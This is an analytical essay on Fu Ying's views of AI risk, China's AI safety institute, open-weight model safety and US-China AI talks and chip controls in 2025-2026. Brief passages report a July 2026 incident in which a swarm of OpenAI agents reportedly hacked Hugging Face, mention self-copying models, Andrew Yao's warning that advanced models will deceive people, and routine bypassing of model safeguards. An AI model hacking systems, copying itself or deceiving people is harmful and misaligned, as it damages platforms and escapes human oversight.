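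CnAISDA can represent China in talks with foreign institutes and advise the Chinese government. It does much less than the British and American institutes, which test companies' models for dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research team of its own. Three of its members do test models, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of that work sometimes unclear.

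The launch took place in February 2025. Sources that give June are probably using the date of the Carnegie study. At the Paris event, the organisers circulated a six-point initiative that calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning thresholds for models that might pose catastrophic risks. Both ideas, and some of the wording, also appear in the Venice statement that Fu had signed five months earlier. The initiative omits the statement's stricter parts, such as compulsory safety cases and independent audits. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the event, had also signed the statement, so the overlap does not show that Fu drafted any of the initiative.

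She seems to have acted as a spokeswoman. Singer and colleagues include her among the notable figures involved in building CnAISDA and call her its "clear public champion". Yet they note that its website does not mention her, and the organisers did not name her in their account of the launch. She explained the network to foreigners on the panel and in her newspaper article, and she was well suited to the job because many of them already knew her.

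CnAISDA's next large public event was a session on development and safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its members presented safety commitments, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) ("China AI safety commitments framework released"). The framework expands the pledge Chinese companies signed in December 2024, adding international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models. It is still a pledge, not a law. One of the opening speakers headed a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that Singer and colleagues had guessed might be CnAISDA's backer. IT Home named four Turing Award winners among the guests but did not name Fu, who had been in the city that week for the IDAIS meeting.

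### The dispute over open source

Fu uses "open source" to describe models whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and run, such as DeepSeek's R1. Specialists call these open-weight models. The models behind ChatGPT in early 2025 were not open-weight, since users could reach them only through OpenAI's computers.

Fu argued in Paris that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. CISS reported this as a concession about open-source technology in general. Silicon UK reported Fu as saying that open models can be easier to regulate, a different claim that does not appear in the BBC report it drew on.

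Her claim about detecting problems is sound, within limits. A researcher who has a copy of the model's parameters can run any test on the model without the company's permission. But the parameters are a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell how the model works just by reading them.

Solving the problems is harder. If OpenAI finds a flaw in ChatGPT, it can correct the model on its own computers, and every user gets the correction. DeepSeek can publish a better version of R1, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, so anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

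Participants at the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, discussed this difficulty. In their statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints in full, the signatories called releases of the most advanced open-weight models "irreversible" and said that people routinely bypassed the safeguards in current models, particularly open-weight ones. They expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement. Fu had presented her view of open source as that of Chinese academics and companies, but by 2026 these two scientists, among China's best-known in computing, had endorsed much of Bengio's worry.

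The London signatories saw few ways to make an open-weight model safer. One was to remove dangerous material from the training data. They proposed this for biology and thought it might slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, but warned that it would not be enough alone. Filtering would probably help less against hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software can work out much of what it needs to break into it. For hacking, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay to allow time to repair weaknesses.

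Developers would have to take both measures before release, which supports Bengio on the main point, because the outside scrutiny that Fu values begins only after the parameters are public.

Closed models are not safe either. The London signatories called the safeguards on AI systems in use "far from adequate" and asked the makers of closed models for stricter identity checks and closer monitoring. Fu's complaint about secrecy is also fair, but publishing the parameters is not the only way to address it. The Venice statement that she signed would give independent auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records, so outsiders could look for flaws without criminals getting a copy of the model.

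The Beijing statement is harder to reconcile with Fu's defense of open source in Paris. Its signatories wanted governments to be able to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models, but a government can do little of either once a model's parameters are on the internet. The two positions are consistent only if developers withhold the parameters of any model that crosses a red line. The Chinese version of her Paris remarks allows for this, since she defends open source "at the present stage" (现阶段), a phrase that CISS's English version omits.

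## Does her case against US technology restrictions hold, and has she had influence?

Fu's third level of concern, geopolitical interference, is a different kind of thing from the other two. A misread scan or a model that copies itself is a way for AI to harm people, while interference is an obstacle to preventing such harm. She argued in Paris, and in her newspaper article, that it belongs on the list anyway. She did not number her steps, but the argument needs three premises:

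1. People can keep advanced AI under control only if the leading powers cooperate.
2. Rivalry between those powers destroys cooperation.
3. US restrictions on Chinese technology drive the rivalry.

If all three are true, an American limit on chip sales endangers Americans too.

### How she states the case

In her February 2025 article, Fu wrote that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. She described two lines, one for innovation rising steeply and one for China–US relations falling, which meet at an intersection that "should never have happened". The image isn't evidence for her case, because the lines have no common scale and could be drawn to cross anywhere. More clearly, she thinks the safest path would combine American invention with China's wide use of AI.

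For the first premise, she relies on her reply to Kissinger in 2019, which has become more confident in the retelling. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, Fu (2025) recalled saying that with cooperation "we'll find a way to keep AI under control". In the newspaper article, her wording is "we should be able to find a way". But in her essay on major-power responsibility, she recalls asking whether the two countries could work together or would use technology to harm one another. That is closer to the notes CISS published, which contain no prediction about AI, though she may have said more on stage than CISS printed.

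The essay, from the journal Horizons, is undated. Fu must have finished it after September 2025, because she cites a Chinese safety framework from that month. But much of it reads as if she wrote it in 2023. She calls a US government meeting of May 2023 recent, and describes Europe's AI Act, which became law in 2024, as still on its way. The date matters because she complains that the "sitting" US administration has shown little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. If she meant the Biden administration, its officials met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. If she meant the Trump administration, the complaint was fair in late 2025 but outdated within months.

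### Huawei in Munich

Fu publicly challenged US restrictions well before she called them a safety problem. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2020, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, urged Europeans to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. The transcript, *Speaker Pelosi Remarks at Munich Security Conference* (Pelosi, 2020), includes a question from an unnamed member of China's National People's Congress. Fu confirms that she asked it in *My take-aways from 2020 Munich Security Conference* (Fu, 2020).

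Fu said that China had let in Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, and had used Western technology for four generations of mobile networks without any threat to Communist Party rule. She asked whether democracy was "so fragile" that one company could threaten it. Pelosi replied that anyone who wanted a free flow of information should stay away from Huawei. Peter Limbourg of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle told Fu that her argument would be more credible if China let in the BBC, Twitter, Facebook and his own channel.

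Fu wrote afterwards that Pelosi had been "parroting the prepared script" and that many people appreciated the challenge. Fu had some support, since Pelosi's reply in the transcript begins by addressing people who were applauding. But Limbourg had found the weak point in Fu's argument. The Chinese government let in the Western technology it could control and blocked much of what it could not, so it too treats some foreign technology as a political threat. Fu's question also did not address the practical worry that Beijing could make Huawei spy on or disrupt the networks it supplies. A robust democracy has as much reason to worry about that as a fragile one. However, Pelosi had invited the question by arguing mainly about values.

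### Safety without an agreement

The first premise is most plausible for accidents that cross borders. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that the incident supports international cooperation, because an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the damage. The incident is better evidence for open release, because anyone can download an open model and use it in an emergency without an agreement between governments.

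Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. He rejects the idea that control depends on a joint effort, though the two would still exchange warnings and testing methods. He argues that a country should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He accepts that this approach may not be enough.

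His argument leaves Fu with a weaker premise, that cooperation improves the odds. That fits her wording, since she said only that the machines are "more likely" to win if countries fight each other with AI. But a government may accept a restriction that worsens the odds if it brings enough security in return.

### Agreements during a chip dispute

Some evidence supports the second premise. After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But Beijing has also broken off talks, suspending consultations with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation in July 2024 in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. Lifting the chip controls would not have settled that dispute.

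In 2026, however, both rivalry and cooperation grew. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. China called the accusation groundless. By 26 September, the two governments had nonetheless agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported.

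In mid-November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Three days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

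So rivalry does not rule out agreement. But a promise to keep humans involved requires little change if both armed forces already intend to do so. Nobody has yet tested whether the two governments could agree on a measure that requires real sacrifice, such as delaying the release of a powerful model.

### The case for the controls

Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Training and running powerful models takes large numbers of these chips, so a shortage slows both military and civilian AI in a rival country. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and wanted the United States to slow China's progress too, partly by keeping the chip restrictions. On this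 safety argument, a lead gives American companies room to be careful. Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", which is Fu's first premise.

Fu's own 2019 claim that a commanding lead in AI brings an overwhelming military advantage helps the American case for restrictions. An American official who believed her would have a strong reason to stop China from gaining such a lead, and a Chinese official would have the same reason to resist. According to aisafetychina's summary of his views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls this a paradox, because both countries may become less secure the harder each seeks safety in a technological advantage.

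The third premise therefore has the cause partly backwards, because restrictions are a result of fear of the other side as well as a cause of it. China also makes its own choices. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, because China was building its own. He has an interest in playing down the effect of US policy, but his account fits Fu's 2019 prediction that China would respond to forced separation by developing its own technology. The restrictions make the rivalry worse, but removing them now would probably not end it.

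Some restrictions do directly harm safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave selected organisations access to repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the group included no Chinese institutions and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. They accept that access might help Chinese defenders but consider it politically impossible in Washington. This exclusion supports Fu's case better than chip restrictions do, because it withholds a defensive tool. But hackers could use the same model to find flaws to attack, so Anthropic had a safety reason to keep the group small.

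### Talking while the controls stay

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want to keep the controls out of the AI talks altogether. They propose that technical experts from both governments regularly compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks, which would not require either side to give anything up. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls but agrees that such controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, is stricter, writing that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for chips.

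The two governments have not separated AI from trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the September talks took place within their regular trade consultations, which also cover tariffs. This gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but makes it easier for either side to use the safety talks as leverage in a trade dispute.

Xiao Qian of CISS gives the best reply from Fu's side, though she asks for less than Fu does. She criticises Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda. She wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. She also says scientists need to be able to meet without fearing that it will make their future travel harder.

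The leaders reached their agreement in Shenzhen days after the kind of restriction Xiao had warned about, so following her advice on timing was not essential for a statement of principle. Technical work may be easier to disrupt than meetings between presidents, which can go ahead when relations are tense, because a researcher who fears visa trouble may stay at home.

Even some Chinese commentators now assume the controls will stay. In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue suggests a list of areas for cooperation alongside "competitive red lines", with strict limits remaining on military AI and advanced chip design.

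### What she wants from the United Nations

Fu makes few specific requests of the UN in her recent writing. In her February 2025 article, she treats the UN mainly as the place where countries adopted the Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity. In the Horizons essay, she endorses Xi's Global Governance Initiative, under which countries would write rules together and respect each other's development paths. She does not propose a new UN agency or say who would check that countries keep the rules. The IDAIS statements she signed go further on verification.

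This is close to government policy. In 2023 the foreign ministry supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and on 31 July 2026 China's UN ambassador again presented the UN as the platform for major decisions (China Daily, 2026). Fu also uses official language in the essay, describing China's record as "guided by President Xi Jinping's Thought on Diplomacy" and accusing Washington of a Cold War mentality.

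Fu emphasizes a special duty of the two strongest countries more than the UN position does, but the Chinese government does too. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), foreign minister Wang Yi said in October 2026 that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together. Fu had said much the same in 2019. Wang may have picked up the idea from her or from colleagues, or reached it himself, since it is an obvious thing for a Chinese diplomat to say.

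The UN route also faces American opposition. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US–China talks that Fu has promoted for years are more promising in the short term.

### Her ideas and the official record

Several official steps resemble ideas that Fu, her centre or the Brookings–CISS talks had put forward earlier.

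| Official step | Earlier unofficial idea |
|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva: officials meet to discuss AI | Fu and Allen call for official talks in 2020 |
| November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both unofficial teams hold this view by spring 2024 |
| May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue | Fu urges cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February |
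| September 2026: the governments agree on a channel for AI incidents | Xiao proposes ways to communicate about AI incidents in May |
| November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions | Both unofficial teams affirm human oversight in 2020 |

The order of events fits the idea that the experts influenced their governments, but most of the rows have other explanations. aisafetychina credits the nuclear statement to the official meeting in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander think that each government already favoured human control for its own reasons and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. The Geneva meeting followed years of unofficial talks, but they describe it as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

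They identify Anthropic's announcement about Mythos as the turning point in the revival of talks in 2026. They do not credit the Brookings–CISS talks, although Brookings published their article and would have had reason to claim a success.

Bessent said the United States had proposed the incident channel, so it may not be a win for CISS. An American participant in the unofficial talks could have passed the idea on, but hotlines are an old remedy, and officials could easily have thought of one themselves. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

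The unofficial talks have brought together former American officials, scholars close to the Chinese government and at least one scholar from a Chinese military university, so conclusions from the talks could reach people in office. No public evidence shows that either government made a decision because of the talks. Such evidence would be hard to find even if they had influenced a decision, since participants keep much of what they say confidential.

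Sheehan argues that unofficial talks on less sensitive subjects can be useful without changing policy. When experts discuss a risk in detail, each side can tell whether the other has thought about it seriously, even if neither trusts the other's promises. The talks Fu helped to start have been useful by that standard. Xiao is less satisfied because, she writes, experts have already discussed many of the technical issues, and the main obstacles are political ones that unofficial talks are poorly suited to removing.

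The Carnegie Endowment counted Fu among China's key policy entrepreneurs on AI, while Stuart Lau of the South China Morning Post suggested in 2020 that her fame may have faded since she left the foreign service. Limbourg and Bengio challenged her arguments in person. Sheehan and the Brookings authors discuss chips and safety without mentioning her.

### Other Chinese voices

Zeng Yi goes further than Fu on extinction. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term, and he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence.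 The memo also lists Xue Lan among those worried about deadly AI, but the remark it quotes from him is about agreements between countries being too fragmented.

Fu has signed warnings of existential risk, but when she writes about the danger herself, she usually also criticizes Washington. The memo's quotations from the three men contain no such criticism, although its compilers were looking for encouraging statements and had little reason to include any. The memo also quotes Xiao, who is the closest to Fu in profession and outlook, but it does not quote Fu. Xiao has also written of existential risks, and she attributes distrust to both governments.
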